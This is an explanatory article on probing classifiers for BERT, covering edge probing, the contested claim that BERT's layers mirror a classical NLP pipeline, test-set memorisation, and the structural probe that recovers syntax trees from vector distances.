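# What probing shows about linguistic knowledge in BERT, and when it supports causal claims

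## BERT, its internal vectors and the probing classifier

Probing is a method for studying what a neural network encodes about its input. A researcher takes a trained network, collects the vectors (lists of numbers) it computes on the way to its output, and trains a small separate classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from them, such as whether a word is a noun or where a phrase ends. If the probe predicts well, the property is in some sense present in the vectors. From 2018 on, researchers ran many such experiments on BERT, a language model from Google, and reported that it encodes parts of speech, syntax trees, entity types and semantic roles. Other work often cited these findings as if they also explained how BERT makes its predictions, which requires different evidence.

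Researchers began looking inside language models partly because they were dissatisfied with benchmark scores as a measure. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, points out that models passed the human baseline on two prominent language benchmarks within months of the benchmarks' release, although few people considered the underlying tasks solved. Some models had learned shortcuts, such as guessing that two sentences contradict each other whenever a negation word appears. Linguists have spent decades describing language in detail, so their work can supply narrower questions than how high a model scores.

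### How BERT turns text into vectors

BERT is short for Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers. A transformer is a network built from a stack of layers, in which each position in the text takes in information from other positions through attention. BERT is an encoder, so every position can draw on the words to its left and right, whereas in GPT models each position can draw only on those to its left. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) presented two main sizes of the model. The base version has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, which are the numbers set during training, and the large version has 24 layers and 340 million parameters.

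A tokenizer first splits the text into whole words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. Each token's initial vector is the sum of three learned vectors, one for the token itself, one for its position and one for the text segment it belongs to. Each layer then takes in and outputs one vector per token, with 768 numbers in BERT-base and 1,024 in BERT-large. BERT-base has 12 layers, so an input of ten tokens gives 120 layer vectors. Probes take these layer vectors as input. The vectors depend on context, so "ring" gets a different vector in a sentence about telephones than in one about weddings.

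Google trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, mainly by having it fill in missing words. The training program picked 15% of the tokens at random, and BERT had to predict the original token at each of those positions. BERT also had to judge whether one passage really followed another, but that task matters less here. Neither task uses grammatical labels, so BERT was not explicitly trained to encode any parts of speech that a probe finds in its vectors.

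To predict a word, BERT passes the last layer's vector at that position, call it h, to an output layer that holds a vector e_w for every entry w in the vocabulary. In outline, the probability of w is

P(w | h) = exp(e_w · h) / Σ_v exp(e_v · h)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The product e_w · h is a score that grows as h points more in the direction of e_w, and the formula (a softmax) turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The output layer receives nothing except h. Whatever BERT has worked out about the missing word has to fit into those 768 numbers.

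Most applications need BERT to do something other than predict missing words. To sort film reviews into positive and negative, for example, a developer adds a new output layer to BERT and continues the training with labelled reviews. This process, called fine-tuning, changes all of BERT's parameters, so its vectors afterwards differ somewhat from those the original training produced.

Devlin and colleagues also tested BERT with its weights frozen, feeding its vectors into a new network trained to mark the names of people, places and organisations. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of names a system finds with the share of its finds that are correct. Vectors from the top four layers gave 96.1 on the development data, against 96.4 for fine-tuning all of BERT-base. BERT's starting vectors, before any layer had mixed in context, gave 91.0, presumably because a word's identity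 is a strong clue and the new network could combine neighbouring words by itself. The aim was practical, but the setup is close to that of a probe, which also predicts linguistic labels from frozen vectors.

BERT is small by present standards, but researchers still commonly use it in 2026, largely because there is so much earlier work to compare with. Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) examined five language models in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, then chose BERT for their experiments on specific tasks, partly for that reason. *'Layer su Layer'* (2026) trains a separate probe on every layer of four models from the BERT family to look for an Italian noun-preposition-noun pattern. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) does something similar for sentence patterns such as the one in which a verb takes two objects.

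### Masked and unmasked input

A researcher can give BERT the whole sentence *The letters from Paris arrive late*, or replace *arrive* with a placeholder called the mask token, so that the input is *The letters from Paris ___ late*. BERT produces a vector at the fifth position in both cases, but the two vectors are not interchangeable, because only the first is computed with *arrive* in the input.

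*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) compared BERT-base's results with a word visible and with it masked. When the word was visible, BERT's top prediction at its position was correct 94.12% of the time, since the model mostly has to repeat its input. When the word was masked, the figure fell to 56.98%. The accuracy of a part-of-speech probe fell much less, from 92.34% to 84.40%. The vector for a visible word can carry the word itself, which for a word like *the* determines the part of speech, whereas the vector for a masked word can hold only an expectation, drawn from the context, about what kind of word belongs there.

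BERT's pretraining procedure replaces 80% of the tokens selected for prediction with the mask token, replaces 10% with a random token, and leaves 10% unchanged. Devlin and colleagues chose this mixture to reduce the mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning, where the mask token never appears. The mismatch affected frozen vectors somewhat more than fine-tuned ones. When the researchers used the mask token every time, BERT's named-entity recognition score fell from 94.9 to 94.0 with frozen vectors and from 95.4 to 94.9 with fine-tuning.

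Probing studies commonly use unmasked input. Anyone who cites such a study to explain how BERT fills in hidden words is therefore applying findings about vectors from unmasked input to vectors from masked input.

### The properties that researchers look for

Elazar and colleagues used six kinds of label, which together cover most of those that recur in the BERT literature. The labels for parts of speech and dependencies come from an English treebank, and those for entities and phrases come from OntoNotes, another collection of linguistically annotated sentences. The last column below gives the accuracy of a classifier that always predicts the most common label.

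| Property | In *The letters from Paris arrive late* | Number of labels | Always guessing the commonest label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | *letters* and *Paris* are both nouns | 12 | 31.76 |
| Fine part of speech | *letters* is a plural noun, *Paris* a proper noun | 45 | 13.22 |
| Dependency label | *letters* is the subject of *arrive* | 41 | 11.44 |
| Named entity | *Paris* is a place | 19 | 86.09 |
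| Phrase start | a noun phrase starts at *The* | 2 | 59.25 |
| Phrase end | that noun phrase ends at *Paris* | 2 | 58.51 |

A dependency analysis links each word to the word it depends on and labels the link. *The* depends on *letters* as its determiner, and *letters* depends on *arrive* as its subject. A probe for dependency labels has to predict the label but doesn't have to find the other word.

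Subject-verb number is another recurring property. The plural *letters* requires *arrive*, not *arrives*, even though the singular *Paris* is next to the verb. Number is convenient for experiments because it has only two values in English and because researchers can test it in BERT's behaviour, by checking whether the model gives the correct verb form the higher probability.

These properties overlap. The fine part-of-speech label of *arrive* rules out the third person singular, and most subjects are nouns or pronouns. A probe that detects one property therefore often detects part of another, and for the same reason it is hard to alter just one of them in the vectors.

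### The probing classifier

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the method a compact notation. The original model f maps an input x to an output ŷ, after training on an original dataset D_O of pairs (x, y). For BERT, x is a text with some words hidden and y is the hidden words. The vector or vectors that f computes at layer l are f_l(x). The probe g maps them to a guess ẑ about a property z:

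f: x → ŷ

g: f_l(x) → ẑ

The probe is trained on its own dataset, D_P, which contains pairs (x, z), such as sentences with a part-of-speech label on every word. This training does not use the original answers y. Belinkov writes the probe's score as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P) because it depends on all four arguments. A more powerful classifier or a larger probing dataset can therefore raise the score without any change to BERT.

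The part-of-speech probe of Elazar and colleagues is about as simple as probes get. They took 100,000 random tokens for training, each with one of the 12 coarse labels. BERT-base processes the sentences, and for each token the researcher stores the last layer's vector h next to the correct label. The probe computes one score per label,

s = Wh + b

where W is a table of 12 rows and 768 columns and b is a list of 12 numbers, and it picks the label with the highest score. That makes 9,228 numbers to learn, against BERT's 110 million, and training changes only these. The researcher then runs the probe on tokens from outside the training set and counts how often it picks the right label. The result was the 92.34% mentioned above.

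The majority baseline, which always guesses the most common label, gets 31.76%, so the part-of-speech probe makes about 89% fewer errors than the baseline. Elazar and colleagues' named-entity probe reached 93.53%, which looks slightly better. But because most words are not names, the majority baseline for that task is already 86.09%, and the probe removes only a little over half of the errors. For this reason, a property counts as decodable only if a probe predicts it from the representation better than a stated baseline does. The majority baseline is also lenient, since a probe can beat it just by learning which label usually goes with which word.

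'Layer su Layer' states the assumption behind probing, which is that a probe's performance reflects how accessible a property is in the representations. Its probes, like many on BERT, are linear and run layer by layer, which lets researchers plot accuracy against depth.

Researchers were already using probing classifiers when Google released BERT in October 2018, and BERT was an obvious model to apply them to. Belinkov traces the method to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on static word vectors, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. In 2016 Shi, Padhi and Knight probed a neural translation system to find out how much syntax it had learned without having syntax built in. Alain and Bengio proposed the same technique for image networks that year, and several groups probed vectors for whole sentences between 2016 and 2018.

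### From decodable to used to explanatory

Suppose BERT assigns *arrive* a much higher probability than *arrives* in *The letters from Paris ___ late*, and a probe can predict from the vector at the gap that the missing verb should be plural. A researcher might draw any of three conclusions.

The most modest is that number is decodable from BERT's representation. The probe's accuracy, with a suitable baseline, is direct evidence for that.

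A stronger conclusion is that BERT uses the encoding of number. This means that if somebody changed the encoding from plural to singular and let the rest of BERT run as usual, the probability of *arrives* should go up and that of *arrive* should go down. The probe's accuracy cannot establish this, because f and g never interact. BERT finished its training before the probe existed, and its output layer computes word scores from h with its own vectors e_w, not with the probe's table W. Suppose plural and singular cases differ along a direction in the 768-dimensional space that is at right angles to every e_w. A probe could use this direction to identify number perfectly, but by the formula for word prediction, moving h along it would leave every word's score unchanged. With 30,000 output vectors, such a direction is unlikely, but one that makes very little difference to the predictions is quite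 possible.

The strongest conclusion is that BERT's use of number explains its behaviour, here its preference for *arrive*. BERT might use number in general but prefer *arrive* here for another reason, for instance because it is the more frequent word after city names. In a clearer example, BERT may well use part of speech to decide that an adverb belongs at the end of the sentence, but that cannot explain why it prefers *late* to *early*, since both are adverbs.

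Researchers have not always distinguished between the information a probe can extract and the information the model uses. Belinkov found that they took good probing performance as a sign of the information's "quality", "readability" or "extractability", often without defining these terms, and sometimes as a sign of how the model achieves its behaviour. For example, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema preferred linear probes in 2018 because they thought a more complex classifier might infer features that the network does not use. That concern is sensible, but it doesn't imply that the network uses the features a linear probe finds. Belinkov notes that early work largely assumed it did.

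*Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation* (2026) still cites work from 2019 as having confirmed that BERT's 12 layers form "a carefully constructed linguistic pipeline", and on that basis picks layer 8 as the place to observe the shift from structure to meaning. Four months later, Liu and colleagues, writing about the same line of research, called the idea "heavily contested" because it was unclear whether the probes had simply learned the linguistic properties on their own.

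Elazar and colleagues questioned the inference that BERT uses a property because a probe can decode it. They removed properties from BERT's vectors and measured how its word predictions changed, a method they named amnesic probing. They concluded with a call for "increased scrutiny of claims that draw behavioral or causal conclusions from probing results". For each property that a probe has found in BERT, such scrutiny means asking what else a researcher must show before the finding counts as an explanation of BERT's behavior.

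## Word and phrase properties found in BERT, and the claim that its layers form a pipeline

Many linguistic properties belong to a whole phrase or a pair of words rather than to a single token. To handle all of these in the same way, *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probing, which treats every label as a link, or edge, attached to one or two spans of a sentence. Claims that BERT encodes entity types and semantic roles (who did what to whom) rest largely on this work. A follow-up using the same method produced the better-known claim that BERT's layers process language in the order of a traditional language-processing pipeline.

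### How edge probing works

Suppose a sentence contains *eat strawberry ice cream*, and a researcher wants to know whether BERT's vectors encode that the ice cream is the thing eaten. The dataset supplies two spans, *eat* and *strawberry ice cream*, and the correct label for the relation between them. BERT processes the whole sentence with its weights frozen. For each token in the two spans, the probe takes a weighted sum of the vectors from all layers, using weights it learns in training. It then pools each span, whatever its length, into a single vector by averaging the token vectors, again with learned weights. The probe joins the two span vectors and passes them through a small two-layer network that gives a separate probability for each possible label.

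The probe receives only the vectors inside the spans, so any information it uses from the rest of the sentence must already have reached those vectors through BERT. Human annotators have marked the phrases, and the probe only labels them. Its scores therefore aren't comparable to those of a parser, which has to find phrases as well as label them.

As a baseline, Tenney and colleagues trained the same probe on BERT's starting vectors. This baseline can learn that *Disney* is usually a company, but it cannot use any words outside the span. The table gives F1 scores for BERT-base.

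| Task | Example of what the probe must decide | Without context | With context | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | *brand* in *a global brand* is a noun | 88.4 | 96.7 | 8.3 |
| Phrase type | *is a global brand* is a verb phrase | 68.4 | 86.7 | 18.3 |
| Dependency label | *Atmosphere* is the subject in *Atmosphere is always fun* | 80.1 | 95.1 | 15.0 |
| Entity type | *Disney* is an organisation | 90.9 | 96.2 | 5.3 |
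| Semantic role | in *Mary pushed John*, Mary is the pusher | 75.4 | 91.3 | 15.9 |
| Coreference | *Disney* and a later *it* are the same thing | 74.9 | 90.2 | 15.3 |
| Proto-role | in *Mary pushed John*, Mary is aware of pushing | 79.2 | 86.1 | 6.9 |
| Relation | in *The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure*, the pressure is the cause | 57.4 | 82.0 | 24.6 |
| Difficult pronouns | in *Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy*, *they* are the characters | 54.3 | 54.9 | 0.6 |

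Tenney and colleagues concluded that context helps mostly with syntax and comparatively little with semantics. The proto-role result fits this conclusion, as does the gain of only 2.1 points on a second proto-role dataset. The gain on difficult pronouns is well within the margin of error of about 3 points. Semantic roles also fit when separated by type. Core roles, such as the one who acts, depend closely on syntax and gained 18.7 points, while roles such as purpose and cause gained 9.5.

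But this summary fits the older networks in the study better than it fits BERT. Ordinary coreference, which the researchers counted as semantic, gained as much from BERT's context as dependency labels did, and relations gained more than anything else. The researchers attributed the relation result partly to keywords, since a word like *caused* almost identifies the relation by itself. They tested this on ELMo, an earlier network that processes text word by word in both directions. Giving the baseline the sentence's words without their order accounted for more than 70% of ELMo's gain on relations. The researchers offered no such explanation for coreference. The small gains for parts of speech and entities are also easy to misread, because the baseline left little room for improvement. For parts of speech, context removed over 70% of BERT-base's remaining errors.

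Two further controls show that access to neighbouring words can be enough to beat a baseline without context. When the researchers replaced ELMo's trained weights above the word vectors with random ones, the probe kept somewhat less than 30% of ELMo's improvement over the baseline, because even a random network mixes neighbouring words into each vector. Giving the baseline direct access to two words on either side closed 79% of the gap to ELMo. The researchers didn't run either control on BERT.

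### Simpler probes on seventeen tasks

Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, used a linear probe, usually on one layer at a time, to measure what is easy to extract. Their baseline was GloVe, a set of static word vectors. They also compared the probes with the best earlier systems built for each task without pretrained contextual vectors.

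On the ten test sets that allow this comparison, linear probes on BERT-large averaged 85.07, against 59.94 for GloVe and 83.44 for the specialised systems. BERT did especially well at identifying the relation a preposition expresses, such as time in *in October* or place in *at this hotel*. On this task the probe scored 79.17, compared with 66.89 for the best earlier system and 40.79 for GloVe. Context therefore helped greatly on a task about meaning, so the contrast between syntax and semantics depends a good deal on which tasks are used to measure semantics.

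The result for named entities was weaker, at 84.44 against 91.38 for the best specialised system. A low score like this can mean that the vectors lack the information or that a linear probe is too simple to extract it. Liu and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with ELMo. On detecting grammatical errors, the linear probe scored 29.37, and adding a hidden layer raised this to 47.45. Adding a small recurrent network instead, which could gather more context itself, gave only a slightly higher score of 48.90, so the vectors apparently contained the information but not in linear form. Another task was to predict the type of the phrase three levels above a word in the syntax tree. The linear probe scored 67.50, the one with a hidden layer 78.80, and the one with a recurrent network 84.96. Because gathering more context helped here, Liu and colleagues concluded that ELMo's vectors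 had not captured everything the task needed.

The best layer varied by task, but in BERT and the other transformers it was usually near the middle. Liu and colleagues thought some semantic properties probably appear in higher layers because they happen to help predict words. They doubted that higher layers exist to encode higher-level meaning.

### The pipeline claim

Language-processing software used to work in stages, each building on the output of earlier ones. One program labelled parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones identified names, semantic roles and coreference. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) used edge probing to find where in BERT each kind of information becomes available, and reported the same order from earlier to later layers. The main results come from the 24-layer BERT-large.

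They measured depth in two ways. The first uses the weights with which a probe combines the layers. If h_ℓ is a token's vector at layer ℓ, and layer 0 is the starting vector, the probe receives

h = γ Σ_ℓ s_ℓ h_ℓ

where the weights s_ℓ are positive and add up to one, and γ is a number that scales the result. The probe learns both along with its other parameters, separately for each task. A large s_ℓ means that the probe found layer ℓ useful. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

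centre of gravity = Σ_ℓ ℓ · s_ℓ

For the second measure, the researchers trained a series of probes for each task. The first, P_0, has only the starting vectors, P_1 also has layer 1, and so on up to P_24. The gain from layer ℓ is

Δ_ℓ = Score(P_ℓ) − Score(P_ℓ₋₁)

and the expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains, starting from layer 1:

expected layer = Σ_ℓ ℓ · Δ_ℓ / Σ_ℓ Δ_ℓ

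Suppose a network has three layers and its four probes score 80, 86, 89 and 90. The gains are then 6, 3 and 1, and the expected layer is (1×6 + 2×3 + 3×1) / 10 = 1.5. The 80 points available at layer 0 and the 10 points that no probe achieves don't affect the result.

The reported order was parts of speech, parsing, entities, semantic roles and coreference, and it was roughly the same in BERT-base. The position of entities is doubtful, because layer 1 already resolved many of the entity examples, which gave the task a low expected layer, and the paper omits entities when it lists the order in its results section. The two measures also gave different results, with most of the gains in layers 1 to 7 but the learned weights concentrated on layers 9 to 20. Tenney, Das and Pavlick suggested that shallow statistics are enough to guess many cases in the early layers, and that harder cases need the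 later layers.

Tenney and colleagues then looked at individual sentences in BERT-base, where the pipeline order often did not hold. One sentence begins *he smoked toronto in the playoffs*, where "toronto" is a sports team. According to their conference poster, the preferred entity label changed from a place to an organisation across layers 3 to 7, although the semantic role (Toronto is the one that got smoked) had settled by layer 2 or 3. In *china today blacked out a cnn interview*, the label for "today" changed from common noun to proper noun across layers 3 to 5, and from a date to part of an organisation's name in layers 4 and 5.

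The researchers concluded from these cases that BERT revises low-level decisions using higher-level information, but the measurements don't establish this. Each label comes from a separately trained probe with access to one more layer than the last, so BERT itself never outputs "place" and then withdraws it. In the Toronto sentence, the role settles at an earlier layer than the entity type, but both could depend independently on the words *smoked* and *playoffs*. To show that the role affects the entity type, a researcher would have to change the encoding of the role in an early layer and check whether the entity type changes in later layers.

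### Objections to the layer order

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, repeated the expected-layer measurements on BERT-base for seven tasks. They confirmed the results but rejected the interpretation, because the tasks also differ in context length, the span from an example's first relevant token to its last. An entity name may take up two or three tokens, while the two mentions in a coreference example can be far apart. For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations, the expected layer rose as they included examples with longer contexts. A task can therefore rank late simply because its dataset contains examples with long contexts.

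Slobodkin and colleagues split each test set into bands of examples with similar lengths. Within every band, dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities. But if all the dependency examples are at least 9 tokens long and all the entity examples are 3 to 5 tokens long, dependencies have the higher expected layer. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined in different proportions. They could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks by varying the mix of lengths in each test set. There are 5,040 possible rankings, so the order isn't arbitrary, but it isn't a fixed property of BERT.

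A fairer comparison gives both tasks the same distribution of lengths. Slobodkin and colleagues calculated the difference between two tasks within each length band, then averaged these differences, weighting them by how often each length occurs in one of the two datasets. The adjustment increased the gap between one pair of tasks more than fiftyfold, a change of 1.24 layers, and reduced another pair's gap by 86%. It also reversed the order of the tasks in some pairs.

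Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, object to the measures themselves. Tenney, Das and Pavlick had judged by eye from charts that two measures, the expected layer and the centre of gravity, showed a consistent trend. Niu and colleagues calculated how closely each measure follows the pipeline order over the eight tasks. The expected layer correlated very strongly with that order (r = 0.933), but the centre of gravity correlated only weakly (r = 0.319, p = 0.44), which could easily be chance with eight tasks.

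Even the strong correlation is hard to interpret, because the expected layer does not distinguish a task that BERT resolves late from one that it resolves gradually. If a task's gains were spread evenly over all 24 layers, its expected layer would be 12.5. That is much higher than for a task with most of its gains in the first few layers, even though the evenly spread gains are not concentrated in late layers. According to Niu and colleagues, the three most semantic tasks have no particular location in the network. The largest single gain came within the first four layers for every task, and at layer 1 for six of the eight. Niu and colleagues considered the pipeline claim "at best, inconclusive", since the data are equally consistent with BERT processing surface, syntactic and semantic information side by side through all the layers.

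Niu and colleagues found much the same problem with another 2019 paper, in which Jawahar and colleagues had placed surface information in BERT's lower layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. The surface tasks, such as judging sentence length, peaked early, at layers 3 and 4, but the syntactic and semantic tasks overlapped. The three syntactic tasks peaked at layers 6, 7 and 9, and the five semantic ones at layers 6, 7, 9, 9 and 12. Rank correlation between a task's best layer and its supposed level was 0.596 for all ten tasks but only 0.269 without the surface ones. Picking a best layer can also exaggerate small differences. For verb tense, layers 6 and 11 were only 0.3 percentage points apart.

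The same paper also introduces GridLoc, a probe that learns weights over both layers and word positions and can set them differently for each sentence. The layer with the most weight varied between sentences and also between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. GridLoc again separated surface tasks from the rest, while syntactic and semantic tasks overlapped.

These objections are about where information becomes decodable. In a pipeline, later stages must also depend on the results of earlier ones, and none of these measurements test that dependence. Elazar and colleagues' removal experiments, which alter the vectors at a chosen layer, come closer to testing it.

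### Test items that a probe can memorise

Overlap between training and test data can also raise probing scores. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets from the two large probing studies of 2019. Many test items also occur in the training data, always with the same label. If *Google* appears in training only as an organisation, a probe can memorise that label and classify *Google* correctly in the test without using context.

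By their count, a probe could solve 98.06% of the part-of-speech items from OntoNotes in this way, 70.53% of the entity items, 45% of the phrase types and 32.07% of the semantic roles. For relations the figure was only 3.35%. The part-of-speech figure may be too high, because the 2019 study's probe without context scored 88.4 on labels from the same corpus. The differences between tasks are still large enough to matter for the pipeline claim, because a dataset in which the word itself usually determines the label favours early layers. The expected-layer measure excludes what layer 0 already solves, which reduces this problem but may not eliminate it.

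Ray Choudhury and Kalra then removed the items that a probe could memorise and retested linear probes on BERT-base and a copy with random weights. On parts of speech, accuracy fell from about 97% to 82% with the trained BERT and from about 62% to 17% with the random copy. On entities, it fell from about 93% to 88% with the trained BERT and from about 51% to 36% with the random copy. Repetition had therefore inflated the scores and hidden part of the difference that BERT's training makes.

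That difference doesn't appear on every task. On difficult pronouns, the trained BERT scored 48.37% and the random copy 49.70%. On deciding whether two words in the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed sentences, have a syntactic link, they scored 64.45% and 63.14%. A probe with a hidden layer did show a gap on this second task, 86.72% against 80.05%. Ray Choudhury and Kalra concluded that much of the suspicion about edge probing, which arose because random networks scored nearly as well as trained ones, was due to problems with the test sets.

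### What else researchers reported, and how they phrased it

*A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) reviewed more than 150 studies of BERT, a body of research already known as BERTology. For entity types, relations, semantic roles and proto-roles, the survey relies on the edge-probing results. It also cites a test by Ettinger that used BERT's own predictions instead of a probe. BERT ranked "to tip a waiter" above "to tip a chef", and both above "to tip a robin", which suggests some sensitivity to who usually fills a role.

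Wallace and colleagues found that BERT's vectors represent decimal numbers poorly and that a probe trained on those vectors does not generalize to numbers outside its training data. Part of the reason is BERT's tokenizer, which can split two numbers of similar value into quite different pieces.

Entity types are easy to decode from BERT, with an F1 score of 96.2 in the edge-probing study. Yet when Balasubramanian and colleagues replaced the names in a coreference task with other names, 85% of the predictions changed. Rogers and colleagues inferred that BERT doesn't form a general idea of a named entity. At the least, the model's behaviour on that task depended on particular names, which the probe scores didn't reveal.

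The evidence on syntax was also mixed. In fill-in-the-gap tests, BERT generally made verbs agree with their subjects, even in meaningless sentences. But in Ettinger's experiments, its predictions stayed the same after she shuffled the words or removed subjects and objects. Rogers and colleagues suggested that either BERT's syntactic knowledge is incomplete or BERT doesn't need it for its tasks. They favoured the second explanation because extra training on parsing had made little difference to BERT's performance in applications. If they are right, syntax could be easy to decode from BERT and still matter little for much of what the model does.

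The survey also repeats a warning from *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, in which Tenney, Das and Pavlick wrote that "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used". Elsewhere in the paper their wording is less careful, as when they describe part-of-speech tags as "processed earliest" and trace BERT's "beliefs" about a sentence. An abstract that Google posted before the paper was published gave the aim as exploring "the computation performed at each layer". The final abstract changed this to quantifying "where linguistic information is captured", which is closer to what a probe can measure.

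Some papers that cite the work repeat the stronger version without the warning. *Comparing BERT against traditional machine learning text classification* (2020) states as its main conclusion that the model "adapts to the classical NLP pipeline dynamically", and infers that BERT can be thought of as a generalisation of that pipeline. Niu and colleagues found in 2022 that both probing researchers and people who build applications widely accepted the layered picture. *CxGBERT* (2020), a study of grammatical constructions in BERT, also cites edge probing but is more cautious, describing probing only as a way to establish whether an encoding "contains certain information".

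## Syntax trees in BERT's vector distances and attention heads

Edge probing starts from phrases that are already marked, whereas a syntax tree specifies which words go together. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether a probe can recover the tree from BERT's vectors. They reported evidence that "entire syntax trees are embedded implicitly" in the vectors' geometry, and other papers often cite this work as showing that BERT knows syntax.

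### The structural probe

The distance between two words in a dependency tree is the number of links on the path between them. In *letters from Paris arrive*, *Paris* depends on *from*, *from* on *letters*, and *letters* on *arrive*, so *Paris* is three links away from *arrive* even though the two words are adjacent in the sentence. The distances between all pairs of words determine the tree, apart from the direction and labels of its links, because any two words at distance 1 must be directly linked. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) adds that ranking the distances from shortest to longest is enough to determine the same structure.

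The structural probe looks for tree distances among the vectors. BERT's vectors encode much besides syntax, so the distances between whole vectors would probably not match the tree. The probe therefore multiplies every vector by a learned matrix B, which can stretch some directions of the space and shrink or discard others. The squared distance between words i and j is then

d_B(h_i, h_j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j))

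In other words, the probe subtracts one vector from the other, multiplies the difference by B, and adds up the squares of the resulting numbers. Training looks for the B that minimises

Σ_s (1/|s|²) Σ_i,j | d_T(w_i, w_j) − d_B(h_i, h_j)² |

where s runs over the training sentences, |s| is the number of words in a sentence and d_T is the distance in the annotated tree. Dividing by |s|² keeps long sentences, which contain many more pairs of words, from dominating. The probe has no parameters except B, and the same B has to work for every sentence.

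Hewitt and Manning used squared distances because these gave better results in practice. Squared distances can also represent any tree exactly, given enough dimensions. For example, *letters* can be placed at (0,0,0), *from* at (1,0,0), *Paris* at (1,1,0) and *arrive* at (0,0,1), so that each link in the tree is a step of length 1 at right angles to the others. *Paris* and *arrive* differ by 1 in all three coordinates, so by Pythagoras' theorem their squared distance is 3, the same as their distance in the tree. Ordinary distances cannot exactly represent a verb with three dependents, because each dependent would have to be directly opposite both of the others.

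A trained probe only approximates the tree. Suppose it gives these values:

| Pair | Distance in the tree | Squared distance from the probe |
|---|---|---|
| *letters*, *from* | 1 | 1.2 |
| *from*, *Paris* | 1 | 0.9 |
| *letters*, *arrive* | 1 | 1.4 |
| *letters*, *Paris* | 2 | 1.9 |
| *from*, *arrive* | 2 | 2.3 |
| *Paris*, *arrive* | 3 | 2.6 |

The six errors add up to 1.5. The formula counts every pair twice and divides by 4², so this sentence adds about 0.19 to the loss.

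To get a tree from these numbers, the researcher computes the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words with the smallest possible total distance. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) names Prim's algorithm for this step. The algorithm starts from any word and repeatedly adds the shortest link between a connected word and an unconnected one. Starting from *letters*, it links *from* to *letters* (1.2), then *Paris* to *from* (0.9), then *arrive* to *letters* (1.4). All three links are correct, so the UUAS (undirected unlabelled attachment score) is 100%. If the probe had placed *Paris* and *arrive* only 1.3 apart, the algorithm would have linked *arrive* to *Paris* instead of *letters*, and the UUAS would have been 67%.

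A second version of the probe predicts a word's depth, the number of links between it and the root of the tree. It uses the squared length of Bh instead of a distance. Depth gives the direction of each link, because the deeper of two linked words is the dependent.

### How much of the tree the probe recovers

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested their probes on Wall Street Journal articles from the Penn Treebank, with every word visible to the model. They trained a separate probe for each layer. The distance correlation in the table below measures how well the probe ranks the other words in a sentence by their distance from a given word. It is a Spearman rank correlation, averaged over sentences of 5 to 50 words.

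| Source of the tree | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linking each word to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo's starting vectors, without context | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| Averages of those vectors, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 |
| Those vectors passed through a random, untrained network layer | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
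| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 |

BERT-base scores 20 points above the best baseline, the random network layer, which is the same size as ELMo's and also mixes context into each vector. The trees from that baseline were mostly simple variations on a chain of neighbouring words, so context in the vectors isn't enough for the probe to construct good trees. None of the four baselines exactly matches BERT, though, because three start from ELMo's vectors and the other, the chain of neighbouring words, uses no vectors.

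The word "entire" is too strong for these results. A 20-word sentence has 19 links, and at 79.8% the probe gets about four of them wrong. With BERT-base, the depth probe identified a sentence's root 88.0% of the time, against 64.4% for the best baseline. Allowing B to produce more than 64 or 128 dimensions did not improve the distance probe further, so a small part of the vector space was enough.

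Hewitt and Manning suggested that this geometry could explain subject-verb agreement, because in the tree a verb is closer to its subject than to any noun between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the paper, illustrates this with four sentences that put more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The probe on BERT-large kept the subject and verb close together, although it made mistakes elsewhere, such as attaching *the* to a verb. When the verb was changed to the incorrect plural form, the distances stayed largely the same. This suggests that the probe does more than match singular nouns with singular verbs, but it also means the distances don't show which form BERT would choose. The post notes that BERT's input included the verb, and that a probe only tests whether a model encodes something "in a manner extractable by my probe".

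The average score also hides large differences between relations. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, calculated the share of links recovered for each of 42 relations, using BERT-base and four other models. Passive auxiliaries and set phrases had the highest shares, while adverbial clauses, such as *because I forgot them*, had some of the lowest. In BERT-base, three quantities accounted for about 74% of the variation between relations: how far apart the related words usually are in the sentence, how much that distance varies, and how diverse the words are that can be the head of the relation (the word on which the other depends).

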